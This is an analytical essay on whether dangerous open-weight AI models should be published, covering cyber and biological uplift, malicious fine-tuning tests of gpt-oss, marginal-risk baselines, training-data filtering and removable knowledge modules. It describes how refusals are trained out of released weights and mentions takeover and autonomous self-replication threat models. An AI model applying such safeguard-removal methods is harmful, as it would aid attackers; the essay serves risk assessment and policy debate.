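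His doubt about hacking was justified. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, four months after the Mythos announcement. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that it could build complete attacks on software by itself, as Mythos Preview could. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on one test involving the Chrome browser, and Mythos Preview in 56. Fasano and the others work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the American government's testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Lambert had said the gap could change, and for hacking it had shrunk. The gap also appears small in biology. In *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the policy institute RAND reported that it had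 tested several open-weight models and found their abilities "quite comparable" to those of the leading models.

Lambert's remaining argument was that far more people could download a model like Mythos than could afford to run it. He guessed that such a model might have 8 trillion weights and need about 100 high-end chips, at roughly $10,000 a day. In his view, publishing it would therefore strengthen the best attackers without "handing a nuke to every teenager". Running it for a month at that price would cost about $300,000, which a successful ransomware gang could still afford.

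Smaller models have made this barrier lower than it looked in April. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3-Flash, a lighter version of Z.ai's model, turned publicly known flaws into a working attack for $20.40 on Z.ai's own service, with 20 minutes of human attention. Once the weights are public, any company with servers can sell access too, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes, and competition pushes the price of each task towards the cost of the computing it uses. The hosting company can still turn away suspicious customers, so an attacker who wants complete privacy has to find hardware to run the model on.

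Computing power is probably an even weaker barrier in biology, because giving advice about a laboratory procedure takes much less of it than making hundreds of attempts to break into a browser. The larger obstacles are physical. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information from a model "one small step" in a long process, since an attacker must still obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it. For biology, this is a better argument that open release falls short of catastrophe than any of Lambert's, and it doesn't depend on how far open models lag or what they cost to run.

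### After "Black October"

In early October 2026 Lambert went further and wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible effect. He argued that warnings of crippled infrastructure were a falsifiable prediction, and that events seemed to be proving it false.

The month then became known as "Black October" after a run of cyber incidents and newly found security flaws. Two of the flaws were in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and may affect versions more than 20 years old, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Security* (2026). At the end of the month, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his claim but said he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a period in which the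 software industry would have to change how it works at great expense.

Most of the other evidence from that autumn supports him so far. In *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses*, Hinton (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts. Recent state-backed attacks mostly exploited known flaws and did not rely on AI working alone from start to finish. According to ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tests models for hacking ability, thinks AI has favoured defenders until now, but he expects states to turn open models such as GLM and Kimi into cyber weapons worth billions of dollars. In *AI #192*, a late-October issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that defenders are on "borrowed time"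 and that there was no major damage because security researchers had carried out most of the important hacks.

A few months without serious harm can test the prediction that open models will soon cripple infrastructure, but they are almost no evidence against a 1% chance that a model will cause a civilisational catastrophe over ten years. If that chance is spread evenly, there is a 99.98% chance that two months will pass without a catastrophe.

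The better reason to think hacking falls short of a civilisational catastrophe is the limited harm it could do. To kill a tenth of humanity, attackers would have to keep power, water and food supplies down across much of the world while engineers worked to restore them. That is hard to imagine even with a much better model than GLM-5.3. Attackers could still cause thousands of deaths, which would pass OpenAI's threshold for severe harm and California's for a catastrophic risk. An open release of Mythos may therefore have posed a catastrophic risk under California law even if it didn't threaten civilisation.

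### Small attacks as a warning

Scott Alexander expects open models to do real damage but doubts that governments would let it grow into a catastrophe. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, he argued that voters and politicians resent paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly once a smaller one has happened. His examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID-19 and the break-in at Hugging Face. If criminals use open models to hack people, he expects billions of dollars in damage, some lawsuits, and then a panic in which governments ban open weights. He thinks the ban would come long before the internet collapsed.

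Bioterrorism worries Alexander more, but its record reassures him. The median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one, and most of the classic agents, such as anthrax, don't scale. He also expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An anthrax campaign that would have killed one person might then kill two, and he thinks those two deaths would be enough to bring a ban.

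He thinks the strongest counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the short period between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He answers that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking will alarm governments enough anyway.

Some invented figures show how much that answer matters. Suppose AI takes a year to go from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold. If serious attempts occur at random about once every two years, the chance of getting no warning during that year is about 61%. If AI raises the rate to three a year, the chance falls to 5%. But a warning is useful only if it leaves time to act. If governments need six months, the attempt has to come in the first half of the year, and the chance of no warning in time is 22% even at the higher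 rate. For hacking, where attacks happen constantly, the chance is almost zero.

Alexander's argument also assumes that the first successful attack will be small. This is reasonable for a poison or for bacteria that don't pass between people. But a pathogen that spreads by itself may kill millions the first time it is released.

Recent Chinese policy partly supports Alexander's account of how governments behave. Researchers quoted in Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* say that hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Without waiting for a fatal attack, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of their new models, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model. But one analyst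 suggests another motive, that Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets. If so, the attacks may have mattered less than Alexander's theory implies.

The same events weaken Alexander's hope that alarm about hacking will also protect people from biological attacks. Withholding a model's weights limits everything it can do, but removing hacking material from the training data leaves its knowledge of biology intact. Neither measure affects models that people have already downloaded. His argument works only if the warning comes from a model too weak to cause a catastrophe, and governments act before anyone publishes one that could. That sequence is likely for hacking and plausible for biology, though for biology the margin for error may be only months.

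### Whether wide access helps defenders

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, signed Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). CBS News later counted more than 70 companies supporting it. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that prohibition is the wrong response.

Part of their case is economic. Open weights let a university or a small business build on an advanced model without training one, and they keep customers from depending on a single supplier. Revolut, a European bank, says it cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* also argues from liberty, and treats government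 restrictions as a greater risk than open models.

These benefits are real, but most don't require a dangerous model. A release should be judged by how much more good it does than the best harmless model people can already download. The signatories themselves recommend efficient, specialised models for everyday work and the most capable ones only for problems that need them. A bank that wants cheaper programming would lose little if the one model able to help cause a pandemic stayed private.

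Their argument about security is different because it does require powerful models. They write that defenders need comparably capable models to detect and answer attacks that use advanced AI. Outside researchers can also examine an open model for weaknesses, whereas a closed one may fail in ways that outsiders can't see. If everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, closed models refused to help the company analyse the attack, so it had to use an open one. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) uses the case to argue that the safeguards on closed models can weaken security.

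Developers could fix part of that problem by giving trusted defenders less restricted access, without publishing anything. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that its selected partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. But this helps only the defenders the developer selects. Lambert considers it untenable for the security of essential infrastructure to depend on one private company's choices. He has a point, especially for hospitals and governments in countries with little influence with that company.

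Both sides also have money at stake. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* points out that Nvidia sells chips and profits if many companies run their own models, and that Hugging Face's business is sharing models. Anthropic and OpenAI are warning about the dangers of AI in general just as cheaper open models threaten their sales, although Alexander lists OpenAI among the companies that support open weights. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, thinks many of the safety concerns are sincere but sees an uncomfortable conflict of interest. These motives affect the two sides about equally, and they are a reason to check each side's evidence.

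Dario Amodei replied in a statement that Anthropic published a few days after the letter. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control, and wrote that Anthropic had never sought to ban them. He thought barring American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing about terrorism, because terrorists are unlikely to be among the legitimate businesses affected. He did not accept that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

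His example is biology, which the letter never mentions. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as it did when the American government sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. A software company can write one fix and copy it to millions of machines within days, though some owners will be slow to install it, whereas a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing before people can receive it. Publishing a model may speed up a vaccine's design, but not necessarily its trials or manufacturing.

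*Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports Amodei on this point, although its author favours open source. The thread describes human bodies as "a roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface", which defenders can't redesign the way they can software. The author thinks people tend to worry too much about terrorists, and sees a more central danger in a state such as North Korea gaining the power to kill billions. If that is right, the cost of running a large model offers even less protection, since a government can afford the hardware.

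Defenders in biology have measures that still work after a model is public. RAND recommends checks on DNA orders, early detection of misuse, and quick response to an attack, along with limits on access to information. Publishing a model mostly undermines the limits on access. The case for open release in biology therefore depends heavily on how good the other measures are, and openness does little to improve them. The signatories have a much stronger case for software, because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the person who will fix it.

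Amodei wants governments to settle the matter by requiring tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The signatories also favour rigorous evaluation, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is a problem for pandemics, because nobody can demonstrate one safely and waiting for a real one defeats the purpose. Testing is also limited, because it can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but whether a country could distribute a vaccine in time depends mostly on the country.

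Alexander finds Amodei's position ambiguous. Amodei supports open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but Alexander says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A government that required testing and blocked the release of any model that failed could leave open weights legal in general while keeping the most capable models private. The Manhattan Institute proposes a related compromise, in which leading American companies would publish capable models on a regular schedule after each passed an independent risk evaluation. It believes models can be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, though it admits the range of such models may be narrow.

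### Greenblatt's weighing of costs and benefits

The open letter gives no estimate of the harm that publication might do, so it cannot show whether the benefits are greater. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research attempts that comparison in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), written after Anthropic said that it could not rule out a dangerous level of biological ability in Claude Opus 4. He estimates that if developers published models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, about 100,000 more people would die each year, on average, than if such models stayed private behind good safeguards. The estimate is very uncertain, and most of it comes from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19.

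He thinks publication would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, 100,000 deaths a year cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset that, publishing the weights would have to raise world output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same models as a service, and he doubts it would. If his death estimate is anywhere near right, the benefits described in the open letter are not enough by themselves to justify releasing a model of this kind.

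Greenblatt nevertheless concludes that the benefits of open release probably outweigh the harms, because it could reduce the danger of AI systems taking over from humanity, which the letter doesn't discuss. He puts the chance of takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20%. He thinks open models could help safety researchers outside the large companies. With the weights, those researchers can study a model's internal workings, train it however they like and use versions without refusals. Open models also make the public more aware of what AI can do, which he thinks could lead to better preparation for takeover and for related dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

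Open release could save more lives than it takes even if it reduces the harm from a takeover only slightly. Suppose developers publish such models for five years before newer technology replaces them, and 500,000 people die as a result. If a later takeover would kill 20 per cent of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people, publication would save as many lives as it took if it reduced that toll by one part in 3,200.

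An effect that small is almost impossible to measure, and publication could also have the opposite effect. Greenblatt acknowledges that open models may help outsiders make AI more capable, which he considers probably bad. If that increased the later toll by one part in 3,200, publication would cause a million deaths in this example and prevent none. The result also depends on his high estimate of the danger. For someone who expects AI to kill 0.1% of humanity on average, or about 8 million people, publication would have to prevent one sixteenth of those deaths, which is much harder to believe. The argument is therefore most persuasive to people who already fear a takeover, and gives sceptics little reason to accept the deaths publication would cause.

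Greenblatt says companies could make the benefits of open weights much smaller by giving outside safety researchers better access to closed models. He would also judge open release differently if he expected governments and companies to handle future risks competently. His case for it depends largely on his expectation that they will behave poorly.

### The point at which the balance reverses

Greenblatt limits his conclusion to models that help amateurs with known kinds of weapon. He thinks open release would probably become harmful once models could do either of these things:

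- **Speed up AI research**, so that developers improve their methods perhaps 1.5 times as fast. Publishing such a model could bring on the more dangerous systems that he most wants to delay.
- **Replicate and adapt autonomously**, meaning that a model could copy itself to new machines and keep itself running without human help.

He thinks release would probably also be bad once models could significantly accelerate biological weapons research, though he is less certain. That capability is close to Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach. He also opposes publishing weights that would reveal important new training methods to competitors who don't already know them.

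Even below these levels, Greenblatt does not recommend open release. He calls it "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and says a company that released a model without approval from a legitimate and impartial body would be acting aggressively. He wants developers of open models to remove virology data from training, which he guesses might cut the risk to a half or a third of what it would otherwise be. He also wants them to press for better checks on DNA orders, which he thinks could remove most of the danger at this level of ability. He considers it unacceptable for a developer to release a model without testing it properly for biological risk.

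Greenblatt nevertheless advises people who worry most about takeover not to campaign against release. He thinks release probably helps them, and because open models are popular, opposing them would lose these people allies they need for other causes. Alexander gives similar advice because he expects the campaign to fail before the first serious attack and to be unnecessary afterwards. He would save the effort for superintelligence, which he thinks would give no warning. Neither regards the models as safe. Alexander accepts that people may die, and Greenblatt's estimate comes to a million deaths in ten years, a thousand times the regulator's limit in the earlier example.

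These are thus three separate questions: whether a model counts as a serious risk, whether its developer should publish it, and whether anyone should spend effort trying to stop that developer. Alexander reports that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral on open weights. Their silence may reflect the same political calculation, so it is not evidence that they consider the models harmless.

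The advice to hold back has a drawback if abilities arrive sooner than people expect. Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that large companies and governments would probably not want to keep publishing weights once models became dangerous enough for the harms of release to outweigh the benefits. Alibaba has kept back its latest Qwen weights, which fits that guess. But a single developer could publish a model that the others would have withheld, and Greenblatt warns that a developer might underestimate what its model can do.

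## Testing what an open release would add

Greenblatt warns that developers may underestimate their own models, so it matters how they test them. Most safety tests send a model harmful requests and count how many it refuses. This count is useful for a closed model, because customers will meet the same refusals, but it is nearly useless for published weights, because anyone who downloads them can train the refusals away.

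OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss shows how misleading a test score can be. On one set of questions about the stages of a biological attack, the published version scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, the same model scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%. A developer who had seen only the zero would not have known what capability the release would make available.

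The developer therefore has to measure the most a capable outsider could get from the weights. Testers do this by altering the model before they question it. Tse and colleagues note that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on how dangerous a modified model could be, and that tests on altered models come closer to the true maximum. Even these tests may fall short of that maximum, since an attacker may be more skilled or more patient than the testers. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

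The maximum also depends on who the outsider is. A student with one computer will get less out of a model than a government laboratory with a year to spare. Zhang wants developers to describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they start testing. Otherwise a developer could see a worrying result and then decide that no realistic attacker would have gone to so much trouble. Medical researchers register their plans before a trial for a similar reason.

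### The malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a detailed test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the method, "malicious fine-tuning", in which the researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it and then measured the result.

The team assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure, and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could collect specialist data and retrain gpt-oss, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The team first trained the model until it refused almost nothing, which did little harm to its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, with a web browser, and separately in hacking, with a security tester's tools. They used OpenAI's best training methods and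 did not publish the altered models.

OpenAI's policy also tracks whether a model can speed up AI research. The team did not fine-tune gpt-oss for this ability because the model was far from the High threshold and a little more training seemed unlikely to bring it there.

They compared the results with o3, a leading closed model that OpenAI had judged below High, and with three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get from it with a jailbreak.

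| Biology test | What it measures | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Written answers about the stages of a biological attack | Above the experts' 20%; below o3; no clear difference from the other open models |
| Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that researchers rarely write down | One point above o3; about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Below the experts' 54%; below o3; slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
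| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing faults in 52 procedures that are not online | Below o3; clearly above the other open models |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Most of its improvement in biology came from no longer refusing requests and having a browser. Asking many copies of the model the same question and taking the most common answer did not help.

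The extra training did very little to improve the model's hacking. The team tested the models on capture-the-flag challenges (puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text) and on five simulated computer networks. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on professional-level puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3 beat both. None of the models got through any of the networks without hints. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system could not.

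The model mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on long tasks, so a little hacking practice did not fix these problems.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that open release might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance what the best models could do. They write that OpenAI decided to go ahead partly because of these results, and that it also considered likely attackers and available safeguards.

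This case for publication rests on two comparisons. One is with o3, and it is only as reliable as OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below High. OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent, a closed model that it treated as High in biology, less than three weeks before it published gpt-oss. A model that matched o3 on SecureBio's tests may not have been far below the High threshold.

The test also compared gpt-oss with existing open models, but this comparison probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added. The team fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the three Chinese models, which would presumably have improved too. When the team compared the published gpt-oss with these models on more equal terms, without a browser, another open model usually scored about as well.

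The test may also have missed some of what gpt-oss could do. The team used little training data and simple tools, and did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for steps an attacker would have to complete. Good answers to them do not establish that anyone could make a weapon, and the small differences between models may be noise. The study is decent evidence that gpt-oss added little in August 2025, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous it was in absolute terms.

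### Ability and refusals in GLM-5.2

Open models have since become much stronger. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. It was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

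SaferAI, a French nonprofit that assesses AI risks, also evaluated GLM-5.2, and considered its abilities separately from its tendency to refuse requests. The Next Web reported the contrast between the two under the headline *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI similarly found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models did, although it may resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI tested only prompt-based jailbreaks.

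The results on ability matter far more for the risk of catastrophe than those on refusals. If Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 to refuse as often as Claude, a casual user of its website would have been safer, but a determined group with the weights could have removed the refusals. A low refusal rate is still a bad sign about a developer's priorities, and it makes misuse easier for people who would not bother to look for a copy with the refusals removed.

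Even measurements of ability can disagree. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also put the model's hacking ability in roughly the same range as Opus 4.6's, but found it less reliable. GLM-5.2 matched the closed models' technical depth on short, well-defined tasks. On a set of long attacks, in which each step depends on the one before, it solved none, while GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did better. A developer that tested only short tasks would have thought GLM-5.2 had caught up with the closed models.

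Such findings can also go out of date quickly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after releasing GLM-5.2, and according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it made the new model solely by fine-tuning the old one. Anthropic's staff judged GLM-5.3 able to build complete attacks on software by itself. The gpt-oss study had found that fine-tuning barely improved hacking ability, but GLM-5.2 was a much stronger model to start from. Z.ai also has more expertise than the attacker OpenAI imagined, since it can build such models from scratch. A well-funded government might have been able to do the same with the published weights of GLM-5.2, and no test of GLM-5.2 as released in June would have measured the result.

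Tse and colleagues recommend retesting a model whenever its training, tools or form of release changes. A developer can retest after its own changes but not after those that other people make once the model is published, so it has to allow for those changes before release.

### Marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that people should judge open models by their marginal risk. If a model explains how to write a fraudulent email, for example, the marginal risk is the extra fraud that people commit because of it, compared with what they could already do with a search engine.

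Under Kapoor and colleagues' framework, a researcher first specifies the threat, then establishes how large it would be without open models and how well existing defences cope with it. The researcher needs those answers before looking for evidence that open models make the threat worse and considering how easily people could defend against the added risk. The researcher should also state the assumptions behind each answer. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little research to determine the marginal risk. Many researchers had shown that a model could produce something harmful without checking whether it was already easy to get.

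This is a fair objection to much of the early alarm about open weights, and it explains why Wallace and colleagues put so much effort into comparisons with other models. But Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. Zhang adds that such comparisons can mislead, because they need a shared baseline and researchers often find it hard to agree on one.

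### Five releases and four baselines

An invented example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose five companies each publish a model, one after another, over three years. Before the first release, the chance that someone causes a civilisational catastrophe within ten years using the available tools is 0.01%. Attackers use the best model they can get, and each release raises the chance by 0.02 percentage points, to 0.03%, 0.05%, 0.07%, 0.09% and then 0.11%.

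Suppose five companies each promise not to publish a model that adds more than 0.03 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe from models people can already download. All five keep their promise, but together their releases make a catastrophe eleven times as likely, and the last one raises the probability above the regulator's limit of 0.1%.

The fifth company could describe its own contribution in several ways:

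| Baseline | Chance of catastrophe without the fifth model | What the fifth model adds |
|---|---|---|
| The tools people had before any of the releases | 0.01% | 0.10 points |
| The strongest model already public | 0.09% | 0.02 points |
| A stronger closed model, treated as though anyone could use it freely | 0.15% | Nothing |
| An equally capable model that a rival will publish in six months | 0.109% | 0.001 points |

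The closed model is the easiest baseline to misuse. It would be a reasonable baseline if attackers could get the closed model's full help. But if its safeguards stop 99% of attackers, the closed model contributes very little to the danger, and the strongest public model is the better comparison. Comparing gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had no refusals has the same weakness, because no attacker could download that version.

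The rival's baseline assumes that the risk is spread evenly over ten years, so publishing six months early adds only 0.001 points, a twentieth of 0.02. This baseline is correct if the rival is certain to publish. But if two companies each expect the other to publish, both could publish for this reason, and neither would count the risk they had created together.

For the fifth company, deciding alone, the strongest public model is usually the right baseline. The other four models are already out, so by holding back it can prevent only 0.02 percentage points of the danger. A regulator writing a rule for all five companies should use as its baseline the tools people had before any of the releases, because its rule could have prevented the whole 0.10 points. The company and the regulator can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model without either being mistaken. Even 0.02 points is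 not necessarily negligible, since for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people it comes to 160,000 expected deaths.

If developers consider only marginal risk, a series of releases that each add a little could bring open models to High or Critical without anyone noticing a jump. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this cumulative effect, as do Wallace and colleagues, who advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

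Because an open release can't be withdrawn, the baseline can only rise. If the third model turns out to be far more dangerous than its developer thought, it stays in the baseline, so the fourth company's model adds less risk by comparison and looks safer to release.

Tse and colleagues suggest testing open models most intensively when they surpass the best closed models, less when they match them, and only lightly when they are well below. This focuses scarce testers on the models where they are likely to find something new. However, the standard loosens as closed models improve. A model able to help with a pandemic could get only light testing because closed models were far ahead of it, unless its developer also reviewed the cumulative trend.

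### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

If a model proves too dangerous to release openly, its developer may be able to make a safer version, for example by filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text that could help with biological weapons. When they then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. Safeguards added after training had failed far sooner. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training,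 but it removed many harmless documents.

This is the best evidence so far that a developer can remove a danger before publication, although it comes from small models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. Larger models may learn more from each document, so a filter that misses a few dangerous ones could fail. Casper and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether larger models need stricter filtering. It is also unclear whether a model could work out dangerous facts from harmless ones the filter lets through.

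OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. Besides filtering out hazardous documents, the company roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without this reduction, and found no noticeable difference in biology. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model trained on half as many biology papers will still learn most of biology, but may not learn a particular technique if its training data never covers it.

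Casper and colleagues conclude from studies of this kind that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does not reliably remove very narrow topics or give lasting protection against simple tendencies, such as a willingness to answer harmful requests.

The best-established failure of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous material when it is supplied, for instance by a search tool, as O'Brien and colleagues found. The model lacks the knowledge but can still read and apply technical documents. Most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from removing its refusals and giving it a browser, so a fair test of a filtered model has to include a browser and relevant documents.

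In the earlier example, 1,000 attackers with the published weights together have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose filtering cuts the chance by 95% for the 900 who don't have the missing documents, and does nothing for the 100 who do. The total falls from 1% to about 0.145%, which is still above the regulator's limit, and the 100 well-informed attackers account for more than two thirds of the remaining risk. The true figure could be lower, since people who can find and recognise the right documents may need less help from a model, or higher, since they are probably more likely to succeed.

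### Hacking data in the new Chinese models

Filtering is harder for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Several Chinese companies tried it in the autumn of 2026.

Moonshot published the most useful figures, though no outsider has verified them. It removed data about hacking from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general programming. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, the model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The measures doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model could still do most of the test, and it outperformed its predecessor.

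Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Its baseline is therefore the best model, open or closed. By that standard K3.1 Pro may add nothing, but despite the filtering it is more capable than the previous Kimi model, which people could already download.

Alibaba said it had removed offensive cybersecurity material from Qwen4-Max's training data while keeping material on how to find and repair flaws. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max, marcado por salvaguardas* (2026) reports that the company's own experts concluded this had made the model substantially better at defence and safer against offensive use. Outsiders can't check this by examining the weights, because Alibaba kept them private. The company also reduced the risk from biological and other weapons, but it did so after training rather than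 by filtering the training data. Those protections will be much easier to remove if Alibaba ever publishes the weights.

Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that month that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) reports that Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI security company Fangcun AI, thinks removing offensive training data strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness.

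Li may be right about the cost, but Moonshot's figures are a reason for caution about the effectiveness. GLM-5.3 is also evidence that fine-tuning can make a model that already programs well much better at hacking. A test of these models should therefore include an attempt to reteach the missing skills, as OpenAI's test did.

### Safeguards that resist further training

Developers can also try to make a finished model harder to alter through tamper-resistant training, which is meant to embed a safeguard so deeply that removing it costs almost as much as training the model again. *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this work promising but says researchers have found it hard to make the protection robust.

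A related method, unlearning, trains a model to lose particular knowledge. Tse and colleagues report that it tends to hide the knowledge rather than erase it, and that a small amount of further training can undo even the best versions. When unlearning succeeds, users can still supply the missing information in their requests, as they can with a filtered model. Tse and colleagues also cite research in which flawed tests made safeguards look more durable than they were. If a safeguard withstands the one kind of tampering a developer tries, another kind may still defeat it.

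A safeguard that only partly resists removal still has some value. If removing it costs $1 million, few individuals will attempt it. But that cost protects the public only if those who pay it don't share the altered model.

Companies also publish separate filters that can run alongside an open model. Mistral, a French developer, released one called Shieldstral that screens text and images, according to The Next Web. Such filters can help an honest business prevent accidents, but they do not stop an attacker. Some researchers are working on encrypted weights that run only with the developer's permission. Nobody has demonstrated this on a leading model, and requiring permission would remove much of what people value in open weights.

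### Removable modules

A newer method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), would let a developer keep dangerous knowledge in its own service and leave it out of the published weights. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a paper from Anthropic and the AI company AE Studio.

GRAM adds a small compartment to the model for each kind of knowledge that could be used for both good and harm, such as virology. Training on virology documents changes only the virology compartment, while training on other subjects changes the rest of the model. After training, the developer can switch the compartment off. A vetted vaccine laboratory could then use the complete model through a closed service, while the public could download a copy without the compartment.

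A developer could get the same result by training two models, one on filtered data and one on all the data, but it would have to pay for both. In the experiments, a single GRAM model behaved much like several models, each trained without a different category of data. Methods like this may also handle sorting mistakes better. If a filter misses a document on virology, the model learns from it, whereas a compartment that already specialises in virology may absorb some of what the document teaches.

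AE Studio describes the research as preliminary and says the largest model in the experiments had 5 billion weights. Kimi K3 is more than 500 times as large. GRAM has not been used in any of the models Anthropic sells, and Anthropic is "not sure it ever will be". AE Studio has publicised Amodei's citing of the method as a promising way to make open weights safer. Its chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, wants American companies to publish strong models with the dangerous parts removed, and AE Studio would benefit if they adopted its method.

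The crucial measurement for an open release is how much work it would take to restore the missing knowledge. Someone with the weights could train a replacement for the missing compartment or give the model the relevant papers. Thieves could also steal the complete model, which would still be on the developer's servers.

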